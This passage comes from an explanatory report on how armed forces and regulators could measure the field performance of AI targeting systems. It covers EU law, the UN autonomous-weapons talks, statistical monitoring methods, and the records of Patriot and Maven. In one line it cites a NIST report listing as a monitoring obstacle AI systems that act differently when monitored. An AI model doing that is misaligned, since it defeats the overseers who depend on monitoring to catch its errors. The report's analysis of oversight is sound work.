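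The act also requires action on bad results. If the agency has reason to think the software presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A provider with reason to think its system no longer complies with the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must generally report a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights, to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

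Several parties can therefore stop the system. The person overseeing it must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The provider can withdraw a version from all its customers, and a market surveillance authority, which neither built nor bought the software, can order a withdrawal or recall. No American or British defence rule grants an equivalent of the authority's power.

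Even so, the act sets no common error rate at which a system must come off the market. It partly makes up for this by requiring the provider to declare a figure, so that results in the field can be checked against it. Voluntary civilian standards work in a similar way. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires the organisation to decide what to monitor, how and when, and lets it set its own target. Callahan notes that the US military adopts ISO standards where appropriate.

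Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as border control, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

None of this applies where a system is on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A version of the company's drone software sold only to an army is exempt, but a product sold to both the army and the border agency stays within the act for its civilian use. Some of the act would work badly for military systems. A death is an obvious trigger for an incident report about border software, but a weapon may kill people while working as intended. A military version of the act would need a trigger closer to the American idea of an unintended engagement, which is hard to define.

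In the act's preamble, EU lawmakers justified the exemption on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. Governments are discussing in Geneva whether it should also contain specific duties for autonomous weapons.

### The autonomous weapons talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked through successive drafts of what a future instrument on lethal autonomous weapons might contain. These drafts don't cover a decision-support system whose recommendations people approve one by one, or a language model that writes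 reports.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have had states test and evaluate autonomous weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that commanders and operators understand what the weapons can and cannot do. States would have to check a weapon against the law of war again after any change that significantly affects how it identifies, selects and engages targets. They would also need internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken that law. The draft does not require states to track error rates in the field. If a drone wasted half its munitions on wrecked tanks, that would not have to be reported, and a near miss involving civilians might not either.

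States should ensure that a weapon can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone that destroys itself after half an hour satisfies this wording even if no person can call it off before then.

The convention already has a precedent for numerical limits on such mechanisms. Under its 1996 amended protocol on mines, no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail on only 1% of those. States could write a similar limit for a drone's self-destruct timer. A limit for target recognition would be harder to write, because a vision model's error rate changes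 from district to district, while a timer's failure rate stays roughly the same.

The draft also contains something close to a legal stopping rule, which prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. A commander who learned that drones were mistaking a style of clothing for a uniform would have a strong legal reason to ground them, but without monitoring data the commander wouldn't know that the rule applied.

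One way to depend less on such data is to restrict what the weapon may attack. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can change status, and the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A model could recognise the bus correctly both times and still be wrong about whether it was a lawful target. A tank's status doesn't change that way, which removes one source of error, though a model can still mistake a tractor for a tank.

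### From a consensus report to two more years of talks

The chair circulated new drafts of the group's report on 7 July and 3 September 2026, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The July draft called for testing in realistic and variable conditions and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions, and the ICRC urged states to keep both. Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asked states to keep the draft's reference to the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon.

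The text was cut in the last days of the talks. In a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains on 3 September why a whole paragraph was removed. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

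The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, saying that it required control and human judgement and included measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The drafts are therefore an unreliable guide to the final wording on deactivation.

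The adopted definition may cover more than its drafters intended. It includes any set of weapons and technical parts "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. Earlier drafts had required the parts to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new phrase could include parts of a loose network of sensors and software just because they might feed an autonomous weapon. On that reading, a platform like Maven could meet the definition on days when it passes targets to autonomous drones, but not when an analyst approves every strike. Anyone monitoring the weapon would first have to establish which software was part of it that day.

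By September more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch also judged the report a sufficient foundation in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), although it thought the text did not reflect all the progress states had made. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed that the November Review Conference open negotiations.

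UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The expert group is to recommend whether the eventual text should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The campaign Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) had asked in March for binding life-cycle measures, but testing duties could still end up as either obligations or advice.

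### An expert draft that goes further

American, Indian, European and Chinese experts have agreed on a duty that the governments' texts lack. They met in unofficial ("track 2") talks between academics and former officials, and after nearly two years completed a white paper in December 2024. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises it. The full list of 22 practices, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), covers both weapons and decision-support systems.

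One practice is that test plans should include a way to check whether fielded systems "continue to meet their performance goals", with "appropriate corrective actions" to follow if they don't. This links measurement in the field to a consequence, which neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Political Declaration does. Like the British performance check, it could expose a fault present from the start. The experts didn't say whether corrective action must include withdrawal from service, or who would order it.

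Under other practices, testers should find out how well operators can supervise a system under operational conditions, and should repeat their evaluation before each move to a different operational environment. Plans should set out what tactical units do when a fielded model needs an update. For generative AI in weapons control or critical decision support, the experts want error modes kept within "negligible limits" that are clearly specified and assessed during testing. That is close to a requirement for a threshold, but one army could take "negligible" to mean one error in a hundred and another could take it to mean one in a million.

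No government has to follow any of this. But the draft is some evidence that people from rival countries can agree on what good monitoring would involve, at least when they aren't speaking for their governments.

### Could states accept a common duty?

One practical argument for common rules is that several armies may buy the same drone or run the same model, and each will see only a fraction of its failures. If five armies each record two odd misidentifications, none of them may see a pattern, but ten similar reports collected in one place would be hard to dismiss. Civilians near a border also have an interest in how well the other side's weapons work. Austria made a legal argument at the preparatory meeting, warning that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law of war.

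Secrecy is an obvious and serious objection. A report that a model overlooks trucks under a certain kind of netting helps the engineers who must fix it, but it helps an enemy who has that netting even more. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September that nothing in the group's report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

The expert draft proposes publishing procedures while protecting results. It suggests that states consider releasing their criteria for how rigorous tests must be and how severe accidents are, along with their standards for legal reviews. Britain and the United States already publish their main policies without revealing how to fool a particular sensor. The AI Act has a similar compromise for the police, who must monitor high-risk systems but need not give sensitive operational data to the provider.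 The need for secrecy therefore justifies keeping error reports confidential, but it is a poor reason not to collect them. Secrecy does limit what allies can learn from each other, because if a warning leaves out the cause of an error, such as netting that fools a sensor, the recipient knows that something is wrong but not what to test.

Some governments object to the duty itself. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it supports human control over these weapons but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Türkiye accepted the September report only on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant direct human control.

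A common duty could require every army to set its own performance target, measure its systems against it and act when one misses it, roughly as JSP 936 does for projects within one ministry. The duty to review new weapons is a precedent, since parties to Additional Protocol I carry it out by their own procedures. But a government could choose a target so low that no system would ever miss it. An army that set its target at 40% precision could keep using a model that was right only 48% of the time and still comply in full. Disclosing targets to other parties in confidence would make low ones more embarrassing, but states would lose some of the discretion that made the duty acceptable.

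The sceptics' strongest argument is that compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles or take samples at a chemical plant, but a drone looks the same whether a person or a program is choosing its targets, and its owner can load different software an hour after the inspector leaves. Checking performance in use would be harder still, because an outsider would need the strike records and some independent knowledge of what was at each target. A state that complied might therefore end up with more cautious weapons than a rival that only pretended to.

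That last worry applies more to limits on weapons than to monitoring them. An army benefits from measuring its own error rate even if its enemy doesn't do the same, because a drone that attacks tractors wastes munitions. Partial checks are also possible. The expert draft proposes that governments consider common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents", and whether an inquiry should ever extend beyond the country concerned. A state could prepare for such an inquiry by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of each weapon's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Investigators could then confirm that the log they received had not changed since the deposit, without having seen it earlier. They could not detect a log whose fingerprint the state had never deposited.

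Allies that run the same software are the most likely to make a shared duty to monitor work, because they already share some secrets and can compare results. Between adversaries, a promise to monitor would depend mostly on each side's interest in weapons that hit their intended targets. That interest is weaker when the errors harm civilians but do little damage to the army.

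## How can performance be measured in the field?

The most direct way to measure a fielded system's performance is to compare its outputs with ground truth, but armed forces usually learn the truth about only some outputs, and those are rarely typical. Software can more easily record how confident a model was, whether its inputs look unfamiliar, how often operators reject its advice and how long they take to decide. These signals can warn of a problem, but they don't measure the error rate. Error rates are also hard to judge from small samples. A system that fails in nearly 1% of uses can still get through 300 in a row without a failure, and it takes about 100 checked outcomes to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 6%.

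### Checked outcomes

A checked outcome is a case where someone has found out what was really there. If a vision model labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher, the check might be a sharper image taken an hour later or a report from troops who reached the spot. With enough checked outcomes, a unit can count how often the model flagged something it shouldn't have (false identifications) and how often it failed to flag something it should have (missed identifications).

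False identifications are much easier to count than misses, because analysts only have to check the model's alerts. To count misses, someone has to search through everything the model didn't flag. In the earlier district example, the 9,811 objects the model didn't flag included 10 of the 100 military vehicles. An analyst who checks 300 of those objects at random has only about a one-in-four chance of finding even one missed vehicle. A unit that checks only alerts will know the model's precision but not what the model missed, which could include an air-defence battery.

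Damage assessment is the closest most armed forces come to routinely checking outcomes. After a strike, analysts study imagery and other intelligence to judge what the weapon hit and how badly. They do this mainly to decide whether to strike again, not to check whether the software identified the target correctly. A burnt-out truck looks much the same whether it carried rockets or food. Damage assessment also covers only what forces struck, so it can't reveal missed targets or correct nominations that a reviewer rejected.

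Damage assessment has also often been slow. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon told Congress that its assessments had been slow and inadequate. Forces have far more drones and satellites now, but they also strike faster. To measure Maven's accuracy on the first day of the Iran war, analysts would have had to reexamine many of the thousand or more targets.

Hospitals have a milder version of this problem, because a doctor can usually ask a patient to come back. Even so, Dolin, Li and colleagues describe the true answers needed to evaluate medical AI as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after release. They also warn that average performance can hide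 a decline in one group of patients. Similarly, a military unit has to sort its checks by light, terrain and sensor to find out whether a vision model does badly at night. If 200 checked outcomes are spread evenly over ten conditions, the unit has only 20 for each.

Evaluators can also use checked outcomes to test a model's stated confidence. Many vision models attach a figure to each label, such as "launcher, 80%". The model is well calibrated if about 80% of the labels with that figure are correct. Calibration matters because a commander may order analysts to look only at alerts above a certain confidence. Calibration can worsen while accuracy stays the same, for example if a model that is right 70% of the time starts to report 95% confidence.

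A unit that tests a model's calibration every day at the usual 5% significance level would get about 18 false alarms a year, even if the model were perfectly stable. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes a monitor that avoids this problem. It in effect places a long series of bets that something has changed, and raises an alarm if the winnings reach 20 times the stake. If nothing has changed, the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. In 10,000 simulated data streams, the monitor detected changes about as reliably as the strongest existing methods, but it took much longer when the change affected only part of the data. Because it looks for changes in calibration, it will not detect a model that has been overconfident since its first day.

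### Unequal checking

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets during a campaign, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers reject 60 of the wrong nominations and 40 correct ones. Forces strike the other 900, including the 40 remaining wrong targets. Only 10 of those 40 mistaken strikes are ever discovered, perhaps because journalists or local officials could reach the sites. The army now has three possible error rates.

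| Error rate | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of nominations | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | The software alone |
| Of strikes | 40 of 900 | 4.4% | The software and its reviewers together |
| On record | 10 of 900 | 1.1% | The errors that someone discovered |

An official could honestly call any of these the system's error rate. Without further checks, the army can calculate only the last one, which is a quarter of the true error rate for strikes and a ninth of the rate for the software. The recorded rate can also fall because fewer errors are discovered. If journalists leave the area and only five errors come to light, it falls to 0.6%, even though forces have struck just as many wrong targets.

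The 40 good nominations that reviewers rejected are even harder to detect. The army didn't strike those targets, so it has no damage assessments to check the rejections against and can't tell whether its reviewers are careful or too timid.

The remedy is to check a random sample of both the strikes and the rejected nominations. A unit that cannot check every kind of case at the same rate can still correct for the difference if it knows how likely each case was to be checked. Suppose 600 of 900 strikes were in open country, with 10 errors, and 300 were in towns, with 30. Analysts check half of the strikes in open country and find five errors, and they check a tenth of those in towns and find three. The raw result is 8 errors in 330 checks, or 2.4%. But each error found in open country stands for two, and each one found in a town stands for ten. The corrected total is therefore 5 × 2 + 3 ×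 10 = 40 errors, which is the true figure and 4.4% of all strikes.

This works only if analysts choose what to check at random within each group, and no correction can account for places that nobody checks. The estimate is also imprecise. The corrected total would have been 30 if the analysts had found two errors in the towns, and 50 if they had found four.

Checks that take less human effort would allow larger samples. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies how to combine a fast but fallible AI checker with a slow human expert, who steps in when the AI's evidence is insufficient. The aim is to keep the statistical guarantees of full human checking with a fraction of the human effort. Its model assumes the human is always correct, but an analyst looking at rubble may be wrong. An AI checker trained on the same images as the targeting model may also make the same mistakes.

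### What a clean record proves

A system may still be prone to failure even if the unit using it has seen no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons against inferring zero risk from zero events and recommended a simple formula. If no failure occurs in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

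If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, because a record with no failures would be surprising at any higher rate. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

A run of 300 trials without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but no stronger claim. A rate just under 1% would mean nearly ten failures over 1,000 strikes. To support a claim of "below one in a thousand", a unit would need 3,000 trials without a failure. The strictest reading of "negligible" in the unofficial expert draft is one error in a million, which would require 3 million such trials.

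Trials count towards the limit only if they are independent and somebody has checked what happened. Three hundred passes over the same ten vehicles are closer to ten trials than to 300. If a drone flies 300 missions and analysts establish what happened on 30 of them, the clean record covers 30 trials and the limit on the failure rate is about 10%.

### Detecting a decline

A commander may care more about whether the error rate is rising than about its exact value. Suppose a model had an error rate of 2% when it entered service, and the unit wants to know if the rate has risen to 6%. The unit will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real rise.

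The unit could decide in advance to check about 250 outcomes and count the errors. A sequential test, in which the unit reviews the evidence after every check and stops as soon as it is strong enough, usually needs fewer checks. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) studies how many checks this saves on average. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control in the 1940s.

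The test keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each outcome changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that outcome is at a 6% error rate than at 2%:

- An error adds ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.0986.
- A correct result adds ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.0417.

One error therefore outweighs 26 correct results. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, and gives an all-clear, meaning that the error rate is taken to be still 2%, when the score reaches −2.944. Three errors in the first 11 checks would set off the alarm, as would four in the first 38 or five in the first 66. If the first 71 results were all correct, the test would end with an all-clear.

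Wald's approximation gives the average number of checks as the average final score divided by the average change in score per check. If the error rate is 6%, each check changes the score on average by 0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267. The test ends at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower limit 5% of the time, so the average final score is 0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944 = 2.65. The average number of checks is therefore 2.65/0.0267, or about 99. If the rate is still 2%, the same calculation gives about 140.

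If analysts check one use in ten, they need 1,000 uses to complete 100 checks. Over that period, a model with a 6% error rate makes about 60 errors, compared with 20 for a model working normally. A force working at the pace of the first day in Iran would reach 1,000 uses in a day. A unit with 20 nominations a week would need nearly a year, and it might have replaced the model by then.

The figure of 100 depends on several assumptions:

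- Outcomes are independent of each other.
- The error rate is 6% from the first check onwards and doesn't change.
- Analysts choose cases at random and judge them correctly.
- The final score lands exactly on one of the limits.

The last assumption is never quite true. A single error moves the score by more than a third of the distance to the alarm level, so the score usually overshoots that level and the real average is somewhat above 99. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* also describes the test as meeting its specified error rates only approximately. Wald's original limits for the average were far apart when the average step was close to zero, as it is here. His *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations* derives tighter ones.

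A hundred is also an average, so an unlucky unit may wait much longer. The wait tends to be longest when the true rate lies between the two values. At about 3.7%, the score has no tendency to move either way. The test then takes roughly 190 checks to finish, and either answer will be misleading.

The unit would restart the test after each all-clear, because monitoring continues. A healthy model would then set off a false alarm in about one run out of 20, or about once every 2,800 checks. If the decline begins halfway through a run, the score may already be well below zero and will take longer to climb. A related method, the cumulative sum chart, avoids this delay by never letting the score fall below zero.

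### Signals that need no ground truth

Because checked outcomes are scarce, developers look for warnings in data they already have. An input-shift alarm compares incoming images with those used in testing and goes off when they differ too much. Dolin and colleagues insist on keeping this test separate from the test for worse performance, which needs ground truth and checks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance.

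The answers can easily differ. The first snow of winter changes every image, yet a model trained in Norway may still work well. Conversely, if fighters start to travel in white vans that only bakeries used before, the images stay the same but the correct label changes. An alarm that monitors only the images cannot detect that change, or a fault that was there from the start, like the clothing pattern in Kwik's story.

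Input-shift alarms can also go off when the inputs haven't changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days on civilian census data that did not shift. One of them, the population stability index, is popular in industry. It sorts the data into bins and compares how full they are. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days, because small batches fill the bins unevenly by chance. With 200 records a day, it raised false alarms on fewer than two days on average, and with 300 it raised none.

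Another detector, MMD, hardly ever gave a false alarm but missed almost every shift Singh introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had the best balance. It rarely gave a false alarm and detected large shifts on up to 90% of the affected days. Singh reports that stricter alarm limits reduced both false alarms and detection, although the paper's detailed tables list the same number of false alarms with and without them. The test data, a table of ages and incomes, are also very different from drone video. The results are a good reason to test a detector on a unit's own data, at the volume the unit actually receives, before relying on it.

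Some newer methods are designed to ignore harmless shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor that needs no ground truth, and proves that it rarely raises an alarm when a shift does no damage. Such a monitor would help with the snow, but it would still miss the white vans.

#### Overrides

Another measure of performance is how often operators reject the system's outputs. A low override rate can mean that the system is accurate or that operators are inattentive. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 target nominations and reject 20, an override rate of 2%. In the first unit, the software made 20 errors and the reviewers caught them all. In the second, it made 100 errors and the reviewers caught 20, so 80 of the 980 strikes hit the wrong target.

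A higher rejection rate can also mislead. In the campaign with 1,000 nominations, reviewers let 40 errors through and rejected 40 good targets. But because they rejected 10% of nominations and the software was wrong 10% of the time, anyone who compared the two figures might conclude that the reviewers had caught every error.

To tell the two units apart, a second team could re-examine a random 100 approvals without knowing that anyone had approved them. It should find no errors in the careful unit and about eight in the careless one, if it has enough time and information to judge. Trainers could also plant known errors in an exercise and count how many the reviewers catch. This gives a clearer result, but people may pay more attention in an exercise than at the end of a night shift.

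#### Time and logs

How long operators take over each decision is easy to record but hard to interpret. A reviewer who decides in five seconds might be careless or might be looking at a picture of a tank in an empty field, while a ten-minute decision might reflect careful study or a break.

Decision times are more useful when a unit compares them with the time a proper check takes, or compares the times for easy and hard cases. If that check involves opening three sources that take 20 seconds to load, a reviewer who approves after five seconds can't have done it. If reviewers spend as long on clear images as on blurred ones, they probably aren't putting more effort into harder cases. A unit can't tell from either comparison whether a decision was right.

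Investigators can use logs to connect the other signals and reconstruct a decision. They need the image the model received, the model's version, the label and confidence it produced, what the operator's screen displayed, and what the operator did and when. A log that records only "target approved" is nearly useless for this. Even a complete log covers only what the system and its operator did, so someone still has to add what was really there, perhaps weeks later and from a different database.

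Some researchers want to combine such signals into a running measure. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), for instance, proposes continuously scoring human control over military AI agents.

### What practitioners told NIST

Civilian organisations struggle with many of these problems too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The researchers began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly with the help of three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The report lists 33 attendees from federal agencies at one, 26 outside experts at another, and 157 people at a third for NIST's AI consortium. The federal participants included staff from what is now the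 Department of War. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers.

The result is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult. It can't reveal how often each difficulty leads to a failure, and it concentrates on generative AI more than on the vision models that find targets. The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: does the system still work as intended? Error rates and drift belong here.
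- Operational: does it provide consistent service across its infrastructure? A map that stops updating would be a failure of this kind.
- Human factors: is the system transparent to the people who use it, and are its outputs of high quality?
- Security: is it safe from attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

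The last category fits weapons awkwardly, though a bombing campaign certainly has a large-scale impact on a civilian population.

The participants, who were civilian experts, mostly knew what they wanted to measure about functionality but were unsure how. They lacked good ground truth, had trouble detecting drift, and asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Directive 3000.09 doesn't include such thresholds either. For operations, the main obstacle was that logs are scattered across many machines, and in Maven's case probably across several organisations too.

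Human factors produced the widest range of problems and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research. Rao and colleagues take this difference as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants said organisations underuse the data they already collect on how people work with a system. One warned that users tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they are unhappy, so the responses would over-represent bad experiences.

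Other obstacles affected every category. Monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are hard to find, and vendors release new versions faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Organisations have little incentive to report incidents. Some participants didn't know what was supposed to happen after someone found an anomaly.

### What war makes worse

A company can usually collect logs from its own servers, but a drone whose radio link is jammed can't send its log, and if it crashes, the log may be lost for good. These losses are unlikely to be random, because the enemy jams hardest where the fighting is hardest, which may also be where the software does worst. Suppose 80 of 100 drones return their logs, and the logs show errors by four of them. The recorded error rate is 5%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the missing drones made an error, to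 24%, if they all did.

Secrecy keeps the people who could recognise a fault from seeing the data that would reveal it. Military systems often run in "air-gapped" environments, which have no connection to outside networks, and one workshop participant asked how to monitor a system there. The engineer who built a model may not have clearance to see the images it got wrong. The intelligence report that identifies a destroyed vehicle may be on a different network from the log of the strike, with nobody authorised to connect the two.

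The NIST report also lists deception as an obstacle, by which it means AI systems that act differently when monitored. In war, the enemy also fakes the ground truth. If a missile hits a convincing decoy, analysts may record a destroyed launcher and count the model's label as correct. If developers then train on that case, the model will learn to label similar decoys as launchers.

An enemy also makes the statistics less reliable. Both the 3/n rule and Wald's test assume that outcomes are independent. But an opponent who discovers that a certain netting hides trucks will put it on all of them, so the errors will occur together. Three hundred trials without an error before the discovery don't predict the error rate in the week after it.

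Finally, slow damage assessment delays every measure that relies on ground truth. For example, a unit might use a model 100 times a day and check one use in ten. If the error rate rises to 6%, the sequential test needs about ten days of checks to detect the increase. With immediate results, the model would make about 60 errors before the alarm. If each assessment takes two weeks, the alarm comes around day 24, after about 2,400 uses and 144 errors.

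## What is known about how such systems have performed in war?

Little published evidence shows how often military AI has been right in war. In 2024 journalists reported accuracy of about 60% for Maven's object recognition and about 90% for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. Neither figure measures how often strikes hit the wrong target. American officials have publicised how many targets their forces struck in the 2026 campaign against Iran, but as of late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the deadliest reported mistake. Some people claim that AI makes targeting more accurate, and others claim that it leads to more errors. Both can be right, because a force that strikes ten times as many targets can make more errors even if its error rate is lower.

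### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

Nobody ever settled the success rate of the Patriot missile in 1991, although television crews filmed many of its attempts. Batteries in Israel and Saudi Arabia fired Patriots at incoming Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Patriot was automated, but its computer followed rules written by engineers rather than learned from data. Even so, the Army had to work out what had happened in each engagement, as a unit using a vision model must today.

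The Patriot missile's official success rate during the Gulf War was 100%. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the rate fell to 96% in testimony after the war, then to 80%, 70% and finally 52%. Time reported that at a hearing in April 1992, an Army general lowered the claim for Saudi Arabia from more than 80% to 70%, and for Israel from 50% to 40%. These revised figures counted Scud missiles that a Patriot had hit but not necessarily destroyed. In only 25% of cases did the Army have high confidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead.

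GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. For another 16%, the evidence was weaker, such as radar data that placed the Patriot close to its target. Together these make up the 25% of engagements where the Army was most confident in its claims, so the evidence was weak for nearly two-thirds of them. GAO concluded that the Army had not collected the data to tell whether the other Patriots had hit or missed.

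The people who measured Patriot's performance had a stake in it. According to the House committee, the Army's team consisted of nine officials from the Patriot programme and related offices, along with staff from Raytheon, the main contractor. The Army paid Raytheon $520,000 for its analysis.

The team relied on two indicators. One was a "probable kill" signal, which the computer recorded when a Patriot exploded near the point where the target should have been. But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a Scud, and at least 45% of the 158 missiles went after debris or false targets. The other was a lack of damage on the ground, but some units never looked for any. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer spent 24 days in all surveying the sites and arrived days or weeks after each impact, when troops had often filled in the crater. The resulting report covered only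 about a third of the Saudi engagements.

The Army also didn't know how often Scuds failed on their own. Some that nobody had fired at broke up in the air and landed as duds, as a successfully intercepted Scud might, so analysts couldn't tell how many of the duds Patriot had caused.

The critics had measurement problems too. Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, studied television footage of roughly 25 attempts and concluded that nearly all had missed by hundreds of metres. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist, replied that a Scud travels about 35 metres between video frames, so the Patriot will always seem to explode too late on film. A delay of one frame can't explain a gap of hundreds of metres. But experts whom GAO (1992) consulted also considered the footage unreliable for counting hits or misses, because it lacked depth and the image quality was poor.

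### Maven's accuracy figures

According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions, such as bad weather. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

Nobody outside the programme can judge how widely these percentages apply without knowing the number and type of images behind them. "Accuracy" might mean the share of labels that were correct or the share of objects that the software found. The comparison is also between software and analysts working separately, but in practice the analysts check the software's labels.

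The percentages also leave out speed. Suppose that in one hour an analyst labels 10 objects and the software labels 1,000. The analyst gets about eight right, while the software gets 600 right and 400 wrong. The software is worth having if people can quickly discard the 400 wrong labels. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, notes that algorithms can exceed people's capacity to identify objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

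A model's accuracy can also change from place to place. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, says in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that Maven's AI wasn't very good when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because developers had not adapted it to snow or tanks. American staff gathered new images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight and began to find Russian vehicles. On one day that year, Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. This suggests that retraining made the models useful, but the count doesn't show how many of the potential targets were real.

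The 60% accuracy figure is probably out of date. CSIS writes that by all accounts the platform has improved dramatically since 2024, but the gains it documents are in speed and staffing, like those of the 20-person targeting cell described earlier. These gains don't show whether the platform has become more accurate.

### Civilian harm after Maven's arrival

Another way to judge a targeting system is to compare civilian harm before and after its introduction. Maven's vision models reached Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years on either side of that date, using records from the monitoring group Airwars. The counts below are from a summary of that comparison, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

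| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and these figures provide none. They are also only weak evidence that Maven increased harm. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer required near certainty. These looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the extra deaths. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the second column combines strikes that involved Maven with strikes that didn't.

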